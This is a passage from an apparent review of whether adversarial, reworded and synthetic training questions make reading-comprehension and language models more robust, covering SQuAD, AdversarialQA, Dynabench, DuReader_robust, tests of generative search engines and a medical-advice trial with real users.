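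Generated examples can also raise an ordinary benchmark score. In 2019, Yang and colleagues added 8,000 machine-made unanswerable questions to SQuAD 2.0's roughly 130,000 training questions. They made half by pairing a question with a similar passage that lacked the answer, and half by swapping a name in the question for another from the passage. F1 on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions rose from 81.9 to 84.4, a larger gain than perturbation training produced in the same experiments. The added questions probably helped because they resemble questions already in the benchmark.

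### Reworded questions and edited passages

Gan and Ng, whose reworded questions had shown that BERT was sensitive to borrowed words, also tried adding machine-written paraphrases to the training data. As an indication of what such training can achieve, Maharana and Bansal's mixture raised F1 on reworded questions from 43.7 to 60.9. But the starting score is suspiciously low, because RoBERTa lost 37 points on these questions, whereas BERT had lost only about 3 points on the mild rewordings that annotators checked.

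Faulty rewordings probably account for part of that loss. Si and colleagues ran the same paraphrasing program on sentences in RACE passages, and annotators judged 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable afterwards, mostly because key information was missing. A model trained on such rewordings may learn to guess what a garbled question meant. That has some value, but it is a different skill from handling the many clear ways people ask the same question.

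Passages edited by Wikipedia editors avoid this problem, because the changes are natural. Wu and colleagues added about 5,300 edited passages, with their questions, to the training set of each version of SQuAD, retrained six BERT-type models, and tested the models on the two small challenge sets. On the SQuAD 2.0 set, F1 on the edited passages rose for all six models, by 1.5 to 4.5 points. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, it rose for four and fell for two. In each set, five of the six models got worse on the original passages.

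Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the relative drop in F1 from original to edited passages, which can make a less accurate model look more robust. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, BERT's F1 fell from 83.7 to 80.1 on the original passages and from 70.2 to 67.5 on the edited ones. The relative drop still shrank from 16.05% to 15.77%, which counts as a gain in robustness by this measure.

The way the questions were selected raises a further doubt. At least one model answered each question in the challenge sets correctly on the original passage and incorrectly on the edited one. Retrained from a different random starting point, that model would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would tend to score lower on the originals and higher on the edits. Most of the retrained models' scores changed in this way. Drawing on the errors of many models weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

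Wu and colleagues also retrained models on thirteen kinds of artificial change to letters and words, and some of these helped more than the natural edits did. This could mean that training on any noise helps, or that any retraining raises scores on questions chosen this way. Retraining the same models on unaltered SQuAD data would show how much of the gain comes from how the questions were chosen.

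### Fine-tuning language models

Language models still have trouble with rewording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on factual questions without passages. In one comparison, the model failed on 84 questions when each was reworded once, and on 182 when each was reworded five times and any failure counted. The rewordings that caused failures were about as long and as grammatically complex as the harmless ones, so selecting long or complex questions for training would not target the weakness.

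In 2025, Choi tried to make three small language models answer reworded questions more consistently by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a limited set of examples. The examples taught the models to restate a question, write a paraphrase of it and check that both versions led to the same option before answering. The questions came from RoParQ, a dataset without passages. Choi measured consistency with RoParQ's XParaCon score, on which each additional point means half as much variation between wordings.

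| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: consistency | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Consistency and accuracy each improved in five of the six cases, but not the same five. On mathematical questions, Llama became more consistent while its accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points, so some of the added consistency came from giving the same wrong answer to every wording of a question.

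Llama's gains in consistency are also likely to be inflated, because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. As with the edited passages, almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent on such questions. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and their consistency on general knowledge rose by 0.19 and 0.07 respectively, compared with 0.44 for Llama. This means that the average variation between wordings fell by about 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen.

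## Training experiments with questions written to fool a model

People who set out to fool a model are less predictable than a program that alters text, because they can ask anything the passage answers. Their questions also cost more to collect than ordinary ones, so training on them should be compared with training on the same number of standard questions about the same passages. In the best experiment of this kind, training on the adversarial questions clearly improved one of three models on other questions written to fool a model. On most other datasets, all three models did worse than when trained on standard questions.

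### How researchers collect the questions

The procedure varies little between studies:

1. A worker reads a passage, writes a question about it and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the same question, and the worker sees its answer at once.
3. If the F1 between the two answers is below 40, the worker has fooled the model and earns more.
4. Other workers check a sample of the questions and their answers.

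The threshold in step 3 allows small differences in wording. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80 and the model counts as right.

Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.75 for five questions and another $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so fooling it every time doubled a worker's pay. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid $2.00 for up to five questions and kept only those that fooled the model.

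Whether a question fools a model depends partly on chance. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT ten times on the same data from different random starting points, then tested the new copies on questions that the original copy had answered wrongly. On average, the new copies gave exactly the reference answer to 18.9% of these questions, which suggests that those errors were specific to the original copy rather than typical of BERT.

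### AdversarialQA

Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure three times on SQuAD's passages, with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa in turn as the model to fool. Workers fooled BiDAF with 59% of their questions, BERT with 47% and RoBERTa with 44%. Each round produced 10,000 training questions and 2,000 for tuning and testing. The three sets together are called AdversarialQA.

These questions are harder to answer by matching words with the passage. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the set written to fool RoBERTa. Fewer of the answers are dates, names or numbers, which models find easily by their type.

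Some of the training questions may be faulty. Bartolo and colleagues had three more people try to answer each question in the tuning and test sets, and discarded the question if none of them gave a matching answer. This removed 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The training questions did not go through this check, so a similar share of them may have a reference answer that three readers would fail to give, though some of those are presumably hard rather than faulty.

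To measure what models learn from each set, Bartolo and colleagues trained them on 10,000 of its questions and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
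| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on any of the three adversarial sets raised RoBERTa's scores on all three kinds of adversarial question. After training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on questions written against RoBERTa, almost as high as the 41.0 it scored after training on questions of that kind. This is evidence that the questions expose weaknesses the models share, not just one model's quirks.

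The gain on DROP is large, but DROP's creators had also used BiDAF to reject easy questions. The last column, Natural Questions, is closer to ordinary use because it consists of questions that people typed into Google. Training on questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on it by 4.1 points and BERT's by 1.6. Training on questions written against RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's score by 1.2 points and BERT's by 5.8. On ordinary questions, training data became less useful as the model that workers had to fool became stronger.

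Mixing the two kinds of data prevented the drop in SQuAD scores. When Bartolo and colleagues added the questions written against RoBERTa to the whole SQuAD training set, the model's F1 on SQuAD stayed at about 86.5, and its F1 on questions written against it rose from 26.7 to 45.9. They did not test these mixtures on Natural Questions.

Some of the benefit found in the comparison with SQuAD could come from more careful writers rather than from trying to fool a model, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Different people wrote the two kinds of question, years apart. Bartolo and colleagues screened their workers by hand and dismissed those whose questions fell below standard. Their workers took between 9 and 12 minutes to write a batch of up to five questions, while SQuAD's workers spent about four minutes on a paragraph.

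### Assigning the writers at random

Kaushik and colleagues solved this problem by assigning workers to groups at random. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote standard questions without a model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. The work took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

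Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size. The "fooled" set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the "random" set received the same number of questions, drawn from all five written to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded. The "standard" set received the same number from the five that the group without a model had written about that passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions, and the three corresponding sets for ELECTRA had about 14,600 each. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on every set.

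On AdversarialQA, RoBERTa did much better after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard ones. Its F1 was 61.9 rather than 55.0 on the questions written against BiDAF, 42.5 rather than 32.1 on those written against BERT, and 32.2 rather than 23.4 on those written against RoBERTa.

The other two models, BERT and ELECTRA, gained less than two points on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa, and lost about five on those written against BiDAF. But BERT gained about five points on two of the three sets when the adversarial questions were added to the 23,100 it had originally learned from. The study's summary, that adversarial data usually helps on other adversarial data, is fair, but the evidence is much stronger for RoBERTa than for the model the question writers were trying to fool.

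The researchers also ran the models on the twelve datasets of the 2019 MRQA competition. Averaging the exact-match scores they report gives this picture:

| Model | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions by the same writers | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

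Every model generally scored higher after training on standard data. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT did significantly better with standard data on nine of the twelve datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them. On HotpotQA, it answered 41.2% of questions exactly right after standard training and 27.2% after training on the questions that had fooled it. The main exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on those questions and 24.4 after standard training.

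This experiment separates the two accounts of training on hard questions most directly, and the result fits the sceptical one. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. BERT's results with the fooled set varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation on SQuAD of 7.6 points, compared with 0.4 after standard training, so a few failed runs may have lowered the average. The losses were also smaller with the questions written to fool ELECTRA. RoBERTa averaged 43.4 after training on those that succeeded and 45.6 after training on standard data, a gap of about two points instead of six.

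### Why the successful questions taught the models less

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored higher on all twelve datasets when trained on the random set than when trained on the fooled set. The random set usually gave better results on AdversarialQA too, where one would expect questions that had fooled a model to help most.

Both sets should consist mostly of questions that fooled BERT. A passage contributed 3.3 questions to the BERT training sets on average, which means that 3.3 of the five questions about it had fooled BERT. At least two thirds of a random draw from those five should therefore be fooling questions. Replacing a third or less of the fooling questions with ones that BERT had answered correctly was enough to raise its average score on the twelve datasets from 23.4 to 30.2.

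One likely reason is that questions that fool a model are less often about dates and names. In samples of 1,130 questions from each set, Kaushik and colleagues counted 148 beginning with "when" and 220 with "who" among the standard questions, compared with 50 and 159 among those that fooled BERT. The random set fell in between. BERT evidently handled dates and names well, and workers who noticed this stopped asking about them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets less practice with two of the most common things people ask about.

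Workers who wrote questions to fool BERT also asked for numerical reasoning more often. Kaushik and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each set by type and found 18 such questions in the random set, 11 in the fooled set and 7 in the standard set. That would explain the good results on DROP's arithmetic questions. When workers faced ELECTRA instead, the counts were 9, 8 and 10 in the same order, so the skew depends on the model they faced.

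The other likely reason is that some questions were faulty, and faulty questions tend to fool any model. One question in the fooled set reads "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks for two things when the worker could highlight only one stretch of text. Another worker asked for the number in the passage "that is one digit less than the largest number", although the instructions ruled out questions about the text itself. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so many faulty ones could have remained. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how many of the errors came from faulty questions, so they can't say how much of the loss those questions caused.

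The easiest way to improve a training set of questions written to fool a model is to keep the attempts that failed. Workers have already written these questions, and discarding them made the training set worse.

### Synthetic questions in the adversarial style

Collecting adversarial questions from people is slow, so an obvious next step is to have a program write similar ones. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a system that takes a passage from Wikipedia, picks out phrases that could serve as answers, and has a language model, BART, write a question for each phrase. BART was trained on AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions and 10,000 from SQuAD.

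The last step corrects or discards faulty questions. Six reading-comprehension models answer each new question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If fewer than five do, but at least two models agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. The system discards questions on which no two models agree.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and called the resulting model SynQA. A larger version also used 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA alone.

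| Training data | Average F1 on AdversarialQA | How often people fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 44.6 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA (baseline) | 63.9 | 17.6% |
| The same, after 314,811 synthetic questions (SynQA) | 67.4 | 8.8% |
| The same, after 1.8 million synthetic questions | 67.6 | 12.3% |

The paper's summary combines the best results from two different models: a gain of 3.7 points on AdversarialQA, and a drop from 17.6% to 8.8% in how often people fooled the model. The larger model gained the 3.7 points, but people fooled it 12.3% of the time.

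The last column comes from an experiment in which new workers, each randomly assigned to a model, tried to fool it. They earned $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each success that an expert confirmed. Each model was tested by 30 to 40 workers, and the percentages are averaged over workers so that a few who wrote many questions don't dominate. With so few workers, differences of three or four points may be due to which workers were assigned to which model. That would explain why the larger version looks easier to fool than SynQA, although the two score almost the same on AdversarialQA. The drop from 17.6% to 8.8% is harder to attribute to chance, and averaging over questions instead gives a similar drop, from 15.5% to 6.7%.

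A model's score on questions written to fool it measures how well it handles people who are paid to defeat it. Someone who asks about a lease or a timetable wants the right answer and has no reason to look for the model's weaknesses.

On ordinary text, synthetic data raised scores on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, with F1 on SearchQA rising by up to 8.8 points. Part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. The baseline scored 90.2 on the competition's version of SQuAD, whereas Bartolo and colleagues had obtained 93.6 on SQuAD's validation questions with a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone. The models trained with synthetic data scored 94.3, which is about normal for RoBERTa.

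### Why the results seem to conflict

Adversarial data made models worse on most out-of-domain datasets in one experiment and better on most of the same datasets in the other. Both results can be right because the researchers compared different things.

| Experiment | Questions under test | What the baseline had instead |
|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues | 10,000 by people trying to fool a model | 10,000 standard questions on the same passages, by other writers |
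| Kaushik and colleagues | 11,300 or 14,600 by people trying to fool a model | The same number of standard questions, by writers assigned at random |
| The SynQA researchers | 314,811 or 1.8 million by a program | Nothing |

Kaushik and colleagues asked which kind of question to collect when the number of questions is fixed. The SynQA researchers asked whether adding a very large number of synthetic questions would help a model already trained on every available adversarial question written by people. Because their baseline was also trained on AdversarialQA, the experiment can't show whether adversarial questions are better than standard ones.

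The randomised study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. BERT averaged 20.2 on the twelve datasets after training on the study's original 23,100 questions. Adding 11,300 random questions from the adversarial writers raised the average to 33.6, while adding 11,300 standard questions raised it to 35.4. The 13-point gain with adversarial data therefore came from having more questions of either kind, but a comparison with only the original training set would make it look like an effect of the adversarial data.

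RoBERTa started much higher and had less to gain from extra data. Its average rose from 46.6 to 47.7 with added standard questions and to 47.0 with added random ones. Adding the most adversarial questions, those that had fooled BERT, lowered it from 46.6 to 42.2.

A fair test of SynQA would use a second program that imitates standard questions to generate the same number of questions, filter them in the same way, and evaluate models trained on each set on the twelve datasets. The SynQA researchers came close to this earlier in their work. They generated about 87,600 questions with a program trained on SQuAD alone and as many with one trained on AdversarialQA alone, then trained RoBERTa on each set.

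| Synthetic questions modelled on | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 80.1 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 33.3 |

With the amount of data held equal, training on adversarial-style questions raised scores on adversarial questions but lowered them by 2.5 points on standard ones. Human-written questions had shown the same pattern. A mixture of both styles scored 84.7 on SQuAD and beat the SQuAD style on all four tests, so variety may have helped more than difficulty. The researchers did not run this comparison on the twelve MRQA datasets, so it is unclear how much of SynQA's improvement there depends on the adversarial style.

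The results of the two studies that did match the amount of data differ less. Both found that training on questions written against a strong model prepares a model poorly for ordinary questions. Bartolo and colleagues' favourable result on Natural Questions came mainly from the set written against BiDAF, a weaker model than any Kaushik and colleagues used. Questions written against a weak model may help more with ordinary questions, because workers can fool it without writing strange ones. Nobody has tested this with writers assigned at random.

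### Differences between models

Some models learn more from adversarial questions than others. BiDAF, which has no large-scale pretraining, learned almost nothing from them. After training on 10,000 questions written to fool it, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind and 20.9 on SQuAD. When trained on SQuAD questions instead, it scored 15.7 on the adversarial questions and 54.3 on SQuAD.

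Adversarial training did less harm to models with more pretraining. In the randomised study, training on the questions that fooled BERT instead of standard ones lowered the average score on the twelve datasets by 9.8 points for BERT, 6.4 for ELECTRA and 5.9 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was also the only one of the three that clearly benefited on AdversarialQA. Kaushik and colleagues mention its larger and more varied pretraining data as a possible reason for its better scores on new text.

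The models in these experiments date from 2017 to 2020. A large language model might lose even less from adversarial training data, since it depends less on the training set for its general ability. It might also gain less, because it could already answer many of the questions that BERT got wrong.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

AdversarialQA and the randomised study each used a model that stayed the same throughout collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that this explained the disappointing results. If researchers retrain the model on the new data and workers then try to fool the retrained model, tricks that used to succeed stop working. Workers have to find new ones, and over many rounds their questions should cover more of the task.

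Their experiment used a task related to reading comprehension, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages, taken from old books, so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for twenty rounds. About 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group remained after other workers checked them.

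Researchers wrote about 1,000 test statements about the same ten passages without interacting with a model. Standard data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, then its advantage disappeared. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The ranking was the same when Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer model, on the three sets. ALBERT scored 85.8% with data written to fool the retrained model, 84.6% with data written to fool the fixed one and 83.1% with standard data.

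This is a success on questions that nobody had written to fool a model. Adversarial statements cost roughly twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still better value, because standard data had stopped helping much by the later rounds. Their early rounds may also explain the loss in the randomised study, which ran a single round and ended up with about three questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues collected 1,100 statements per passage.

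The improvement did not carry over to other text. Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on two other datasets for the same task. One came from sources outside the model's original training data, and the other was HANS, a stress test for models that rely on word overlap. All three final models scored about the same as each other and as the model before the new training. The third group's statements contained fewer of the word-overlap patterns that HANS is designed to catch, but the model trained on them did no better on HANS.

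Twenty rounds of adversarial data collection might therefore suit an organisation whose users keep asking about the same few documents, such as a staff handbook or a product manual. But most users bring documents the model has never seen, and adversarial data had no advantage over standard data on such documents in the experiment.

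## Evidence from real users and deployed systems

All the training experiments so far scored models on prepared test questions or against people paid to fool them. Testing the claim about real applications would require comparing models with and without adversarial training on questions from people who want to know the answers, and no such comparison appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from real search queries, public search engines and a trial in which people asked language models for medical advice.

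### Where the claim comes from

Researchers usually say only that models that aren't robust fail in use, and leave readers to infer that adversarial training would prevent these failures.

In September 2020, Facebook's AI laboratory launched Dynabench, a website where people try to fool a model and their questions become test and training data for the next one. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the launch announcement, promised measurements "closer to the real-world applications we care most about", but reported no test in an application. The company argued that what matters is how often a model makes mistakes when interacting with people, and hoped the site would lead to systems that are more useful to them.

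Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Dynabench*, the paper about the Dynabench site, that models with outstanding benchmark scores "falter in real-world scenarios". They supported this with a long list of stress tests, including Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. In the site's question-answering task, people looking for mistakes asked 36,406 questions, and 33.74% produced an error that other people confirmed. That rate doesn't show how often a model fails someone who isn't trying to trip it up. For hate-speech detection, another of the site's tasks, a model retrained over four rounds scored 94% on HateCheck. HateCheck is an external set of diagnostic tests, so this score doesn't measure performance in real use either.

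Kiela and colleagues acknowledge "a real risk" that the method produces unnatural data. They also say it is less clear whether such data is useful for training in general, and recommend mixing it with other data, preferably from natural sources. Kiela and co-author Kaushik also ran the randomised experiment in which models trained on adversarial questions did worse on most other datasets.

Other papers make the claim more cautiously or use it only as motivation. *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System* (2021) concedes that attacks like Jia and Liang's may not resemble any real threat, but suggests that models which resist them "might be expected to generalize better in other ways". Its example is contrast sets, which are another benchmark. Fu and Barez (2025) begin their abstract by calling insensitivity to paraphrase "crucial" for deploying language models. They present this as the reason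 for proposing a form of perturbation training that imitates paraphrases, not as a result of their work.

### What a field test would compare

A company could find out whether adversarial training helps in use by running an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a system. One version would use a model trained partly on adversarial questions, and the other would use the same model trained on an equal number of standard questions instead. People would then check a sample of answers from each version. Companies may have run such tests privately, so the lack of published ones doesn't show that adversarial training fails in use.

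A search company's report that its results improved after it adopted a new reading model would be much weaker evidence. The company would be evaluating its own product, and the upgrade would usually have changed the model's size, pretraining and training data at the same time.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had both real queries and an adversarial training method of its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe the method, which Baidu developed with two universities:

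1. Insert ten adjustable word vectors at a random place in a training passage, and adjust them until they mislead the model as much as possible.
2. Replace each vector with a real word close to it. The result is usually gibberish.
3. Retrain the model with the altered passages added, and repeat the process up to five times.

The researchers trained models on SQuAD and tested them on its development questions and five altered versions of those questions. The table shows F1 scores for ERNIE 2.0, Baidu's own language model.

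| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Misleading sentence (AddSent) | 64.8 | 70.8 |
| Gibberish (AddAny) | 68.2 | 92.0 |
| Gibberish from a larger vocabulary | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Answer sentence repeated without the answer | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Sentence denying a false answer | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The average score over the five altered test sets rose by 8.4 points, but the two gibberish tests account for more than four fifths of that gain. The average gain on the three tests with readable sentences was 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method strengthens robustness in general, but search engine users rarely encounter gibberish tuned to fool a model, and the paper includes no test on Baidu's queries.

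### What people ask a search engine

Baidu published a large set of search queries in 2017. In *DuReader*, He, Liu and colleagues (2017) first sorted 1,000 questions from a single day of search logs by type.

| | About facts | About opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and other entities | 23.4% | 8.5% |
| Descriptions and explanations | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| Yes or no | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Less than a quarter of the sampled questions were factual ones with a name or date as the answer, the kind that best suits span-marking models. More than half needed a description, usually a summary of several sentences. A third were opinion questions, such as how good a Toyota Corolla is.

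The full dataset has 200,000 questions, each with up to five whole documents from Baidu's search results or its community question site. Crowdworkers read the documents and wrote answers in their own words, and most questions received more than one answer. For "Do I have to have my wisdom teeth removed?", one accepted answer is yes, because they are hard to clean, and another is that it depends, because only troublesome ones need to come out. The adversarial questions in the training experiments nearly always had one short answer that a checker could compare with the model's, so training on more of them does little to prepare a model for a question on which the documents disagree.

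Even DuReader does not accurately represent what users ask. Wei He and colleagues drew it from the most frequent queries and then removed duplicates, so it leaves out rare questions and counts each common question once, however often people ask it.

Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, provides some direct evidence on adversarial training. Bartolo and colleagues found that RoBERTa answered these queries better after training on questions written to fool BiDAF than after training on SQuAD questions. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa gave slightly worse results than training on SQuAD. This is among the closest published tests of whether adversarial training helps in real use, although the people who typed the queries never saw the models' answers.

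### Rewording and misleading text from real sources

Baidu researchers turned DuReader into a test of robustness, *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They set out to use natural text because they thought altered passages and machine-written paraphrases rarely occur in real applications. The test has three parts, which measure oversensitivity to rewording, overstability when text is misleading, and generalisation to new subjects.

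The rewordings were other queries from Baidu's logs with the same meaning as a test question. A matching program that Baidu uses internally found them, and by the company's own count about 98% of its matches are correct. Crowdworkers removed the false ones. The passage and the right answer stayed the same. In one case, BERT correctly answered "56" when asked for Steve Jobs's age at death, but answered "pancreatic cancer" when the question was worded slightly differently.

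To test models on misleading text, experts looked for passages that already contained a tempting wrong answer and wrote a new question to exploit it. One passage says that three kilometres takes 30 to 40 minutes to walk and 5 to 10 minutes to drive. The original question asks about an adult walking. The new one asks about an adult driving, in wording that still resembles the sentence about walking.

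The generalisation part covers school subjects and company reports, while the training data is general.

| Part | Questions | Source of the questions | Selected because a model erred or changed its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, first half | About 600 | Search logs | No |
| Rewording, second half | About 600 | Search logs | Yes |
| Misleading text | About 800 | Experts | Yes |
| School subjects | About 1,200 | Search logs | No |
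| Company reports | About 400 | Templates filled in by a program | No |

Only about half of the robustness test's roughly 3,600 questions are real queries that the researchers chose without looking at a model's mistakes. Tang and colleagues report that models matched people on ordinary test questions and did much worse than people on the robustness test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since about 1,400 of the questions were included because one of the tested models had failed on them or changed its answer, while none were chosen because people got them wrong. The human scores also come from small samples of 200 ordinary questions and 300 from the robustness test.

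The researchers measured oversensitivity by the share of question pairs on which a model's prediction changes:

DPR = (number of pairs with different predictions) / (number of pairs)

In a sample of 100 rewordings, Baidu's ERNIE model changed its answer on 21. It changed its answer on none of the four rewordings that only replaced function words and on 7 of the 30 that added or removed content words. Half of the rewording test consists of cases where some model had changed its answer, so the rate for ordinary rewordings is probably below 21%. The measure also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones and changes in where an answer begins or ends, and users would notice only some of these.

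The results on school subjects are easier to interpret, because nobody selected the questions for difficulty. The large version of ERNIE 2.0 had an average F1 of 58.5, with 31.7 on mathematics, 50.8 on chemistry, 56.4 on language and 73.8 on the remaining topics. One mathematical passage derives the derivative of cos 2*x* in two steps, and BERT gave the intermediate expression as the answer. ERNIE 2.0 also did poorly on some questions about company reports. For reports on shareholders who pledge their shares as security, it scored 73.2 on dates and similar details, but 20.6 on who had made the pledge.

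Tang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject is a key factor in how well models generalise. If so, much of the drop in performance on unfamiliar subjects would remain after training on misleading sentences or reworded questions about Wikipedia articles. For someone who uses a model to read company reports, training it on a few hundred ordinary questions about share pledges might help more.

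The paper tests no training remedy, so its results can't show whether this is right. Jing Liu of Baidu co-wrote both this paper and the one on gibberish, but neither reports the obvious experiment, which is to apply the training method to DuReader's questions and test the resulting model on DuReader_robust.

Such an experiment would still cover only part of what the search engine does. The researchers kept only questions whose answer is an entity, which make up 28% of DuReader, and gave the model a single paragraph known to contain the answer, so it did not have to find the right document.

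### Errors that arise before the model reads the question

When people speak a question, type it or write it in another language, speech recognition, keyboards and machine translation can introduce errors before it reaches the model. *NoiseQA* (2021) studies these errors with test sets that separate the three sources. The paper describes such errors as nearly ubiquitous, since every user reaches a question-answering system through some kind of interface.

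The three sources need different remedies. A typing error usually leaves a word recognisable, so a model can learn to cope with it, as RoBERTa partly did after training on misspelt words. Speech recognition tends to produce correctly spelt words that the speaker didn't say. If someone asks a voice assistant how much land a treaty ceded and the recogniser writes "seeded", a robust model could recover the meaning from the passage. But if the recogniser writes the name of a different treaty, the model receives a clear question with a different answer, and training on hard questions won't help it work out what the person said. The developer has to improve the recogniser or have the system repeat the question to the user.

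*NoiseQA* explores some remedies, but describes its main contribution as identifying the problem and providing a way to measure it. It also expresses the hope that developers will build future tests together with prospective users.

### Public search engines that write answers

Researchers outside a company can test its finished product but can't change how the company trained it. *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions* (2024) reports tests of Bing's chat service in three modes, Perplexity and YouChat. All three services search the web and write an answer with citations. The researchers gave them misleading factual material, once as questions and once as statements, and counted how often this led to a wrong response. The table also gives citation recall, roughly the share of an answer's statements that the cited pages support.

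| System | Misled by questions | Misled by statements | Citation recall, questions | Citation recall, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing (Precise) | 17.8% | 19.2% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Bing (Creative) | 21.6% | 22.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Bing (Balanced) | 22.4% | 24.2% | 70.1% | 68.3% |
| YouChat | 27.7% | 51.5% | 26.1% | 17.1% |
| Perplexity | 31.3% | 31.9% | 65.2% | 65.9% |

YouChat's failures nearly doubled when the material was phrased as statements rather than questions, while the other services hardly changed. The researchers suggest that questions may help a search engine extract better keywords. If so, many of YouChat's extra failures came from finding the wrong pages, and a more robust reading model would not have prevented them. YouChat's citation recall also dropped, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model can also fail to use good pages.

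Searching the web did not clearly protect systems from being misled. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 was misled by 17.3% of the questions, about the same as Bing's best mode. The researchers report no citation scores for that version. These products have since changed a lot, so the percentages are out of date. Outsiders still cannot easily tell a search failure from a reading failure, because they see only the finished answer.

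### People using a model's answers

A correct answer helps only if the user asks the right question and acts on the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial. Participants had to read a medical scenario, identify a relevant condition and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

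| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi argued that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new drugs need clinical trials.

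This was not a test of reading comprehension in the usual sense, because the models answered from general medical knowledge and had no document to consult. It does show how far a model's own score can be from the result its users get. For a system that answers from documents, four accuracy figures would locate the loss:

- *R*, with the right passage and a complete question
- *S*, with the passages that the search component finds
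- *Q*, with those passages and the question as the user typed it
- *U*, for what the user finally concludes

The total error then splits into four parts, for reading, retrieval, the user's question and the use of the answer:

1 − *U* = (1 − *R*) + (*R* − *S*) + (*S* − *Q*) + (*Q* − *U*)

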